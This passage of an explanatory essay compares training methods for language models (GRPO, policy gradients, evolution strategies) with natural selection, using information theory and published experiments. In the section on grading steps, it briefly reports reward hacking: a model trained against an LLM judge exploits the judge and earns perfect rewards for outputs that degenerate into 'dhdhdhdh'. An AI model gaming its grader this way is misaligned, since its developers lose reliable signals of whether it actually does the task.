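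Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, from each reward cuts the variance of the estimate by more than half. A right answer then gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and a wrong one gives −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625, so wrong answers now produce an update too. The average is still 0.1875, because the probabilities always sum to one and so their slopes sum to zero.

### Eight answers to one question

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets this average from the model's own answers. An older method, PPO, usually trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the weight

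(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model gives 8 answers and 2 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two positive weights add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46.

These numbers depend partly on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Some programs divide by seven instead of eight when they calculate the variance, which would make the weights +1.62 and −0.54. For pass/fail grades, the weights depend only on the fraction of correct answers, *q*. With the usual definition of the standard deviation, the formula that *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) starts from gives √((1 − q)/q) for a correct answer and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a wrong one:

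| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to weight | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to weight |

A rare success therefore gets a large weight, and so does a rare failure.

GRPO applies an answer's weight to every token in it, and backpropagation turns the weighted log probabilities into one update for the whole network. The original version also averages over each answer's length, limits the benefit from changing a token's probability too far in one round, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and graded them with a neural network. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition maths and from 82.9% to 88.2% on school maths.

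### Where the guessing is

The candidates in GRPO are answers, and their scores determine which become likelier. As with the language model that proposes code edits, the sampling is only partly blind, because pretraining has made sensible answers much likelier than nonsense. GRPO shifts the probabilities towards the higher-scoring answers, so it doesn't have to store them.

The program does not search over weights this way. All eight answers can come from the same weights, and the program calculates a single update from the answers and applies it without testing any alternative. *Iterative RandOpt* likewise classes PPO and GRPO as methods that explore in "action space" and random perturbation as one that explores in "weight space".

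This explains why adding parameters doesn't hurt GRPO the way it hurts evolution strategies (ES). If a weight has no effect on the model's answers, its policy gradient is exactly zero, while ES would still move it at random. The noise in a policy gradient comes instead from which answers the model happened to sample.

But backpropagation can't show which parts of an answer deserved the grade. It calculates how each weight affects the probability of each token, while the grade covers the whole answer. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A model might take several wrong steps before reaching the right answer, and training then makes those steps more likely along with the useful ones.

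Comparing answers corrects some of this. Suppose a useless phrase appears in one of the two correct answers and three of the six wrong ones. The weights of those answers add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, so training has roughly no effect on the phrase. If by chance it appears in only two of the wrong answers, the total is +0.58 and training promotes it. Over many questions such accidents tend to cancel, but a useless phrase that regularly accompanies good reasoning will keep spreading, just as a useless gene spreads when it often occurs alongside a useful one.

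Grading each step separately should help, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that does so. Karpathy objects that giving partial credit automatically is hard. Developers can ask another language model to judge the steps, but a model trained against such a judge for a long time tends to find the judge's weaknesses. He described a case where the rewards suddenly became perfect while the solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge happened to give full marks.

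### When every answer is wrong

If all eight answers fail, each reward equals the group mean and every weight is zero. The grades give no direction in which to move, however many weights the model has. The same is true if all eight succeed. (The penalty for drifting can still change the weights, but it doesn't teach the model to answer the question.)

So a model that never produces a correct answer learns nothing from pass/fail grades. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of eight answers will contain only failures 92% of the time. With 64 answers per group, this falls to 53%. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, even groups of 64 will almost never include a success.

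Finer grades can help if some wrong answers are better than others. Developers can also begin with easier questions, or first train the model to predict text that resembles good solutions. In text prediction, training pushes the model strongly towards the correct token even if the model gave it a very low probability, so the model doesn't have to produce that token by luck first.

### Bits in a grade and bits in a token

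Information theory gives a way to compare these signals. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a question with a probability *p* of "yes", the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1 in 100, a success is worth 6.6 bits because it is so surprising, but a failure is worth only 0.014. Failures are 99 times as common, so the average is about 0.08 bits:

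| Success rate | Average bits per grade | Chance that 8 answers include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 0.08% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |

Telling a model the right answer teaches it more than telling it whether its guess was right. Someone looking for a number between 1 and 1,000 gets about 10 bits of information from being told the number. Someone who can only guess and hear "right" or "wrong" gets about 0.011 bits from the first guess and needs about 500 guesses on average. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports 60 small training runs that fit this prediction. The task almost guarantees that result, so it is weak evidence about language models.

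For a single question with one right answer, a grade can't carry more information than the answer, because anyone who knows the answer can grade the guess. They carry the same amount if there are two possible answers, since ruling one out reveals the other. With 100,000 equally likely tokens, the correct token carries 16.6 bits, while a grade on one guess carries 0.00018 bits on average.

Each step of text-prediction training also supplies a target at every position. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a token offers up to about 16 bits of information at the start of pretraining. This falls to about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of training, because by then the model can predict much of the text.

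In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a grade. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a difficult maths competition, and a later version used about 23,000. At those lengths, the grade provides less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. He guesses that long software tasks take a million tokens per attempt. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

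*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reaches a similar conclusion from the form of the update. In REINFORCE, the update for an answer y is ∇log π(y) multiplied by a single number that depends on the reward. The program can calculate ∇log π(y) without knowing the reward, so all the update's information about what the grader rewards comes through that number. The limit on this information per answer is the same for small and large models.

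They tested a consequence of this argument. The smallest version of LoRA, a fine-tuning method, adjusts about 3 million numbers in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each provides at most 320,000 bits of information, if each grade is worth a full bit. The smallest LoRA should therefore have more than enough capacity to store all the information in the grades, and it did match full fine-tuning.

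This fits the bits argument but doesn't confirm it on its own, because Aghajanyan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on examples can also work with few adjustable numbers. The other half of the experiment supports the argument better. When trained on large sets of example text, small LoRAs fell behind at a point that depended on their size.

Schulman and colleagues limit the claim to policy gradients. A method that also trained a model to predict its observations could learn much more from each attempt.

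### Why so few bits can do so much

Reinforcement learning is often fast, although the bits argument seems to predict that it should be very slow. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, points out that a language model can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes makes strong gains in ten. Its explanation is that a grade carries little information, but all of it concerns the task. Pretraining supplies far more information, but most of it is about details such as a sentence's exact wording, which hardly affect whether the model can solve a maths problem.

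The number of bits also depends on what the model still has to learn. Suppose a pretrained model can already attempt a type of problem in 1,024 ways, one of which works well. Identifying that method takes 10 bits, however complex it is, while teaching it to the model from scratch might take millions of bits. This is consistent with the success of random guessing on pretrained models, where there are also existing behaviours to select from.

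The post draws the same contrast with older reinforcement learning. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch needed a huge amount of play because they had to learn everything from the rewards. A person picks up such a game in minutes because they have already learned to see and act.

One of the post's other arguments is weaker. It claims that training a model to predict its own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, although prediction gives a target for every token, and takes this as evidence that the extra bits are mostly noise. But the model wrote those answers itself, so the only new information in them is that they passed, which the grades already provide. If the answers are sampled from the current model, predicting them is a policy gradient that gives correct answers a weight of 1 and ignores the wrong ones. The comparison may therefore show the value of learning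 from failures, or of subtracting the average reward, and it is weak evidence about how useful the tokens in ordinary text are.

Ord had already acknowledged that some information is worth more than other information, and that partial credit could increase the amount in each grade. He suspects that a narrow signal will limit the breadth of what a model learns. Pretraining on all kinds of text improves thousands of untargeted skills, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on the tasks that developers choose to grade. The blog post agrees that reinforcement learning's gains are narrow, but adds that pretraining may not generalise any further and may only seem to because the text covers so much.

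### What the model takes in

All these figures are upper limits on what a signal makes available. They don't show how much of it ends up in the weights.

Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he assumes has about a trillion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. If each parameter stores around 30 bits, the model has room for 3 bits per token. But 30 bits is roughly the memory a computer uses to store a parameter. Researchers at Thinking Machines cite experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could retain at most 0.2 bits per token, so most of the 3 bits would be lost. This calculation is rough, because the experiments used artificial data and GPT-4's size is an estimate. But 0.2 bits per token is still 2,000 times as much as 1 bit per 10,000 tokens.

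Learning can also be slow when the training signal contains a lot of information. In the earlier two-parameter model, a single data point determines the slopes exactly, but with a learning rate of 0.0001 gradient descent would need thousands of steps to fit that point. In large models, a high learning rate can waste information because noise from the batches keeps the weights from settling into better solutions. Developers who lower the rate late in pretraining often see the loss drop suddenly, even though the text contains about as much information per token as before.

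So a high ceiling on how much each trial can teach doesn't guarantee fast learning, but a low one does limit learning, because changing the learning rate or the number of weights can't extract information that the grades don't contain.

### What a generation can teach

Natural selection also gets little information from each trial. An organism's whole life results in a number of offspring, with no record of which genes helped.

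In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely a result would be without selection. A gene that one organism in 1,024 carries has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of spreading to the whole population by drift alone. Selection that makes the spread practically certain therefore adds 10 bits.

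Until the better gene has spread, most of the population is less fit than it could be. In the simplest case, this shortfall adds up over the generations to the natural logarithm of 1,024, or 6.9. Dividing the total shortfall by ln 2 gives the information gained in bits, whatever the gene's starting frequency. Kimura took the shortfall to be 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation, or around 35 generations for the 10-bit gene. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

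The figure of 0.199 came from a theory about which mutation rate would burden a population least, not from a measurement. The calculation also leaves out chance and treats a favoured gene's frequency as rising steadily.

A simpler argument gives a limit of the same kind. If two parents have 16 children and 2 survive, selection keeps one in eight, which provides 3 bits of information. Yudkowsky popularised this argument in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and used it to argue for a limit on how much information a genome could maintain against mutation. He later added that simulations with sexual reproduction didn't match his result and suggested that genomes could hold far more.

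In a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay explained why sex makes such a difference. In his model, a genome is a string of bits, fitness is the number of correct bits, and the fitter half of each generation survives. Andrews and Salzberg later generalised the model in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* to compare genetic algorithms with random hill climbing.

Without sex, a genome's share of the population can at most double in a generation, which is 1 bit on Kimura's measure. MacKay found that the population as a whole gains up to about 1 bit per generation.

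With sex, the gain per generation is on the order of the square root of the number of bits in the genome. Suppose there are 10,000 bits and each is right half the time. Organisms then have 5,000 right bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half averages about 40 more right bits than the whole population. When the survivors mate, their children inherit that higher average, and the mixing of genes restores variation for the next round of selection. Going from a random genome to a perfect one takes about 250 generations, an average of 40 bits of information per generation. Without sex, the survivors soon descend from a few similar genomes, and further progress has to wait for new mutations.

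*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that the same square root applies to harmful mutations. If organisms carry 10,000 of them on average, removing the half of the population with the most lowers that average by roughly 100 at once.

MacKay's model assumes that every bit matters separately and equally, that only the genome affects survival, and that the population is large enough not to lose good variants by chance. For a genome the size of ours, about 6 billion bits, the model would give around 30,000 bits per generation. That is hardly believable for a real species, where genes interact, many positions barely matter, and survival depends heavily on luck.

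### A general limit, and why weak selection gets closest to it

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on such a specific model. They compare the range of outcomes that evolution would produce with selection and without it, and count the difference in bits. The limit is

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

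where *N* is the population size and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents. *C* measures how unequally organisms contribute to the next generation. If half of them leave two offspring each and the rest leave none, *C* is 1 bit. An asexual population of 10,000 then has a limit of 10,000 bits, or 1 bit for each organism, the same as the limit for a pass/fail grade.

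Older limits were close to *C*, so this one is higher by a factor of about *N*. The difference comes from how strongly selection acts on each gene. In a population of 100, a new gene with one carrier has a 1% chance of taking over if it has no effect on fitness. If only the carrier can breed, the gene is certain to take over, which adds 6.6 bits. But *C* is also 6.6 bits in that generation, so selection gains 1 bit per unit of *C*. Very weak selection can gain up to 100 bits per unit of *C*, although the total from any one gene is tiny. Under strong selection, much of the difference in offspring goes into making the gene spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result. Kimura's calculation assumed that favoured genes spread reliably, so it described the inefficient case.

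The information in many weakly selected genes can add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining genes, each of which changed fitness by 1%. Selection maintained about 88 bits in total, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, with a *C* of 0.0012 bits per generation. Without recombination, populations maintained less information at the same *C*.

Once a population reaches such a balance, it gains no more information. Organisms still differ in how many offspring they leave, but selection now only offsets new mutations. A population can therefore gain far less information than the limit allows, just as a model can retain far less than a stream of text provides.

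Hledík and colleagues also calculated the limit for humans. With an effective population of 10,000 and a *C* of 0.03, selection could add up to 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's rate. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the genome. They think selection is unlikely to have added this much, because some of it was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and because changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

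## Whether guessing and gradients reach the same solutions

Guessing needs far more computation than gradient descent to train a network from scratch. But if both methods usually produced networks that behave similarly, the choice of method would affect only how much computation training takes, not what the network learns. Two networks can have very different weights and still give the same answers, so the useful comparison is how they do on examples outside the training data.

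### Guessing until a network fits

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks by random guessing. Their program drew every weight at random between −1 and 1 and checked whether the network classified all the training images correctly. If it didn't, the program drew all the weights again. They used LeNet, a small image-recognition network with more than 10,000 weights, and gave it 2 to 32 training images from two classes, such as two handwritten digits.

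Chiang and colleagues showed that the same network, with so many weights and so few training images, could classify every training image correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up a far larger volume than those that don't. If so, almost any method that fits the training data would find a network that also works on new data.

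The training sets had to be tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Coin flips would label 16 images correctly once in about 65,000 tries, and 32 images once in about 4 billion. For sets of up to 1,000 images in ten classes, Chiang and colleagues used searches that improve an existing network, such as by changing one weight at a time. These searches also matched SGD fairly well. But they don't sample evenly from the networks that fit the training data, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

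In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD found each function with how often that function appeared among random networks that fit the training data. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of test examples. Functions that SGD found often were usually common among the random networks too, and vice versa. However, the estimates for random networks relied on an approximation that assumes infinitely wide layers, so Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, doubt that the result applies to practical networks.

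### A better start for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein also repeated the guessing experiment and found that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they collected 2,000 networks from each method. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, it averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, against 82.8% for guessing. When it started from the smaller weights that developers normally use, it averaged 96.3%, while guessing did about as well as before.

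In this kind of network, making every weight in a layer ten times larger makes the outputs ten times larger without changing which class scores highest, so the size of the weights doesn't affect guessing. It does affect SGD, because the slope of the loss depends on how far the right class leads. If it leads by 1, the network gives it a probability of 73%, and the slope is 0.27. If it leads by 10, the probability is 99.995% and the slope is only 0.00005. With large starting weights, training therefore almost stops as soon as the network gets every image right, however narrowly. With smaller ones, training keeps moving the boundary between the classes away from the training images.

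Guessing stops at the first perfect fit, so part of SGD's advantage could come from its extra training after that point. Chiang and colleagues tried to allow for this by rescaling the networks' weights and comparing only networks with similar losses, and they acknowledge that SGD would otherwise have done much better. But when Peleg and Hein stopped SGD early, so that its losses were in the same range as the guessed networks' losses, it still did better than guessing at the same loss.

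They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit all the training images. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, to about the level SGD reaches from an ordinary start. So the typical network that fit the training images was less accurate on test images than the ones SGD finds, at least with so few training images.

Widening the network improved SGD but not guessing. Adding layers made guessing worse, while SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, where guessing generalised worse as the model got wider. They believe this is the first proven case of guessing doing worse than gradient descent. But adding layers helped guessing in their model, so the effect of depth seems to vary with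 the network and the task.

### Larger training sets

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used up to 600, from ten classes. Nobody could find a network that fits that many images by pure guessing, so the three researchers estimated how common different kinds of fitting network are. Their program flips a few weights at a time and records each network's training and test accuracy. The more often it has visited a pair of accuracies, the less likely it is to accept a move to that pair. Once it visits all the pairs about equally often, the size of the penalty on each pair indicates how many networks have those accuracies. The longest run took 645 hours.

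To make this possible, they allowed each weight to be only −1 or +1. The table gives test accuracy for their basic network, which had about 76,000 weights, on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing:

| Training images | Digits, typical random fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical random fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
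| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On digits, the gap shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's own bias matters most when data is scarce, and the architecture matters more as data grows. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and often found that typical low-loss networks did at least as well as ones trained by SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also supports the volume hypothesis, but only for a very small network on a simple task with points arranged in spirals.

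The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two accuracies get closer as they approach 100%. With 30 images of digits, the random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, though, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Equal accuracy also wouldn't prove that two networks had learned the same thing, since they could make different mistakes.

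### Why simple rules take up more room

Random fits generalise as well as they do because many different weight settings produce the same simple rule. A tiny network shows how. It has one input, *x*, and two hidden nodes. Each node multiplies *x* by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies that by an outgoing weight. The prediction is the sum of the two. If each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 possible networks. Suppose the only data point has an *x* of 1 and a right answer of 1. Fourteen of the networks fit it, and they follow three different rules:

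| Prediction when x is −1 | Hidden nodes the rule needs | Networks that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One | 10 |
| 1 | Two | 2 |
| −1 | Two | 2 |

The first rule needs only one node, so the other node can have any of the five settings that switch it off. Guessing settings until some fit therefore finds this rule 71% of the time, though two other rules also fit.

Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that real networks have a similar bias, with a function's probability falling roughly exponentially as it gets more complex. They consider this a better explanation than volume, because whether a network that fits the training data generalises well also depends on the true rule. If the true rule in the example predicted 1 when *x* is −1, guessing would find it only 14% of the time.

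The bias also explains why guessing may need few examples. Suppose one random network in a million follows the true rule. Guessing then produces about a million wrong networks, on average, before a right one. A network that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs has less than one chance in a billion of fitting 200 random examples by luck, so the chance that any of the million does so is below 0.1%. This calculation depends on how common the true rule is among random networks, not on how many weights they have.

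Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version for networks with continuous weights. They imagine drawing a network evenly from all those that fit the data, which nobody could do in practice. If a smaller network can compute the true rule, the large network's error is at most about

(w × d × W × D)/n

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here *W* and *D* are the large network's width and depth, *w* and *d* are the small one's, and *n* is the number of examples. With 10 layers of 1,000 nodes, the large network has about 9 million weights. But if 3 layers of 10 nodes are enough for the true rule, the product is only 300,000. The bound still needs a lot of data, and it doesn't show that gradient descent would pick the same networks.

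These results make it plausible that much of what a network learns depends on how its architecture turns weights into behaviour. If so, any method that fits the data would tend to find simple rules. Peleg and Hein's experiments show that gradient descent adds a further bias, which was helpful in their tests.

### Lottery tickets

Another possibility is that training mostly finds something that was there from the start. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and trained again. The remaining subnetwork often learned as well as the full network had, but it did worse when started from new random values. They concluded that a large random network contains subnetworks with lucky starting weights, and that large networks train well partly because they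 contain so many of these subnetworks.

The lottery ticket hypothesis gives chance a larger role in the starting point of training, but the steps that follow are still not guesses. The winning subnetwork still has to learn, and gradient descent calculates the changes to its weights. Training also never scores the subnetworks separately, though the hypothesis can make it sound like a random draw followed by selection.

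### Similar scores, different weights

In language models that have already been through pretraining, guessing works with billions of weights, because few directions matter. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used this to compare evolution strategies (ES) with GRPO. Both methods started from the same Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, and learned from 200 problems per task:

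| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Maths | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The accuracies are similar, but Hoy and colleagues estimate that ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps and 11 times as much for 300.

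The two methods produced very different weights. In a second experiment, Hoy and colleagues trained one model on all four tasks in turn, with 100 steps of ES per task, and did the same with GRPO. After Countdown, the ES model was 87 times as far from the original weights as the GRPO model, and at the later checkpoints it was 91 to 107 times as far.

Nearly all this distance comes from a random walk. The sideways movements in successive ES steps point in unrelated directions, so over *T* steps their squared lengths add up:

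squared distance = α² × T × d / N

As before, α is the step size, *d* the number of weights and *N* the number of copies per step. With Hoy and colleagues' settings, the formula predicts a distance of 86.8 after Countdown, where they measured 87.3, and 173.7 after all four tasks, where they measured 173.0. The formula assumes that no weight affects the score, yet it closely matches the measurements, so the movement that produced the model's new skills must be a tiny part of the total.

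Hoy and colleagues then blended the weights of the two final models, taking 25%, 50% or 75% from one and the rest from the other. Blending two unrelated networks can produce a very inaccurate one, but these blends were about as accurate as expected from the two originals, or more so. Accuracy therefore doesn't drop much along the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions.

Adding a third parameter, *c*, to the earlier two-parameter model shows how solutions can be far apart and still have such a path between them. This parameter multiplies an input, *z*, that is zero in all the training data. The slope for *c* is therefore zero, so gradient descent doesn't change it, while ES moves it at random. If the two methods' solutions differ only in *c*, they fit the training data equally well, and so does any blend of them. But their predictions differ when *z* is not zero.

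### What the extra movement can damage

Training on one task may leave many of a language model's weights free to change, like *c*, without affecting that task, while other tasks still depend on them. After training on all four tasks, Hoy and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. They had switched off GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so the penalty can't explain the difference. Moving the original model's weights in random directions reduced its general abilities in much the same way as moving them in the direction ES had taken.

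The opposite happened on a test of following precise instructions, where scores rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO. But ES still seemed worse at preserving what the model had just learned. Over three repeats, average accuracy on Countdown under ES fell from 75% to 65% by the end of the other three tasks, although the final figure varied a lot between runs. Under GRPO, it rose from 69% to 71%.

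Abdi and colleagues found forgetting during training on a single task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and periodically tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy was stable under GRPO. After 500 steps, the ES model's weights had moved about 1,000 times as far as the GRPO model's. GRPO had left around 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES had changed most of them.

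Liang and colleagues attributed a similar late decline in training scores to random movement, but here the decline affects an unrelated skill. Stopping earlier or testing more copies would limit the damage, though by the formula above, cutting the distance to a tenth would take 100 times as many copies per step. Abdi and colleagues note that they tracked only one older skill and used only 30 copies.

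Abdi and colleagues also report less favourable results for ES than Qiu and colleagues did. They found that GRPO did better than ES in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. On Countdown with a small Llama model, GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO programs, settings or tests may explain why their results differ from Qiu's.

### How many problems a model can still solve

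ES seems to have an advantage when a model can try a problem many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Suppose model A always solves the same 60% of problems and no others, while model B can solve 90% but succeeds only half the time on each. With one attempt per problem, A solves 60% and B solves 45% on average. With eight attempts, A still solves 60%, but B solves nearly 90%.

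Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, measured this on maths problems, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school maths, ES typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. With enough attempts, some original models overtook the versions trained with reinforcement learning, but none overtook the versions trained with ES.

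For a 7-billion-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues also counted the problems that it gained and lost the ability to solve:

| Test | Gained, ES | Lost, ES | Gained, reinforcement learning | Lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad problems | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva (science and maths) | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

On more than a quarter of the problems it had lost, the model trained with reinforcement learning gave almost the same wrong answer every time. The ES model's wrong answers varied more. This variety also helped when the models voted on an answer, because a correct answer is more likely to win if the wrong ones are spread out.

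Hayes and colleagues think reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of solutions because it keeps raising the probability of answers that earned rewards. They think ES preserves a wider range because it favours weights that still work after random changes. Their results fit this explanation but don't isolate the cause. Another possible reason is that in the original ES experiments, each copy of the model always chose the most likely next word. Once the right word ranked first, making it more likely would not have raised the score.

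Most of the researchers had helped develop the ES method they were testing. For the larger models, they compared models they had trained with ES to reinforcement learning models published by other groups, so the training differed in more than the search method. Independent tests with matched settings would make the result more convincing.

The coverage results and the findings on forgetting can both be true, because the experiments tested different abilities. Hayes and colleagues trained and tested their models on maths, while Abdi and colleagues trained on number puzzles and tested everyday common sense. ES could preserve more ways of solving the kind of problem it trains on and still damage unrelated skills. Hoy and colleagues found some support for this. Training on Countdown with ES changed the model's answers to Countdown problems less than training with GRPO did, but changed its answers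 to chemistry and reading questions more.

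## What each analogy implies about learning efficiency

A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words by age 30. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or around 27 trillion words, about 80,000 times as many. Training is extremely inefficient if it corresponds to one person's learning, but it may be quick if it corresponds to the evolution of the human species.

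### Two ways to match the stages

Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution and human learning to in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt without changing its weights. For example, a model can pick up a pattern from a few worked examples in the prompt.

Steven Byrnes matches the stages differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the code that developers write to the genome, and training to learning within a lifetime. The developers correspond to evolution because they design the learning algorithm.

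| Biology | Buckman's mapping | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent | Engineers designing the architecture and learning rule |
| Genome | Trained weights | Code for training and running the model |
| Learning within a lifetime | In-context learning | Training |

Byrnes argues that automated search suits algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier fits this description because it can run thousands of times a second and needs countless details about what trucks look like. A learning algorithm, however, can take weeks to run, and its principles are fairly simple. He therefore expected people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves and to use automated search only for settings such as the number of layers.

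In-context learning is a partial exception, because gradient descent produced it and nobody wrote the learning method models use. Byrnes granted that GPT-3 learns in a sense but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and on-the-spot human learning. He placed in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

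### Data and storage

Training needs vastly more data than a person gets in a lifetime, though Byrnes's mapping would lead you to expect about the same amount. Counting words leaves out what people see and touch, but people born blind learn language too, so sight can't account for most of the gap. Byrnes attributes the gap to the brain using a fundamentally different learning algorithm, which nobody has worked out yet. He may be right, but then his mapping only matches up the stages and doesn't predict how efficient they are.

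Buckman's mapping better explains the gap in learning efficiency. A network starts from random weights, while a baby inherits the results of billions of years of evolution, so pretraining has to make up for what the network didn't inherit.

The mapping fits less well on storage. The human genome's 6 billion bits take up less than a gigabyte. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up more than 2,500 times as much space. Even at the earlier estimate of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, the model could hold over 300 times as much as the genome. Buckman acknowledges both this mismatch and the fact that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. One reader replied that the useful network inside a large model is probably much smaller than the model's parameter count suggests.

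The content of the weights matters more than their number. A pretrained model's weights encode the names of capital cities and the rules of programming languages, which people learn during their lives rather than inherit through their genomes. Pretraining is therefore at least partly like lifetime learning, and Amodei's middle position fits this better than either mapping.

### Forgetting, and learning during use

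Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one skill ruins another. People's skills usually fade more gradually. Buckman counts this in favour of his mapping, since a species can also lose old abilities as it adapts. But forgetting also depends on the training method. In the Countdown experiments, fine-tuning a model with evolution strategies damaged its common sense, while fine-tuning the same model with GRPO left its common sense stable.

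In-context learning can't overwrite old skills, because the weights stay fixed. It is also fast, since a model can often pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, while fine-tuning usually takes a large dataset. Both facts fit Buckman's comparison with human learning.

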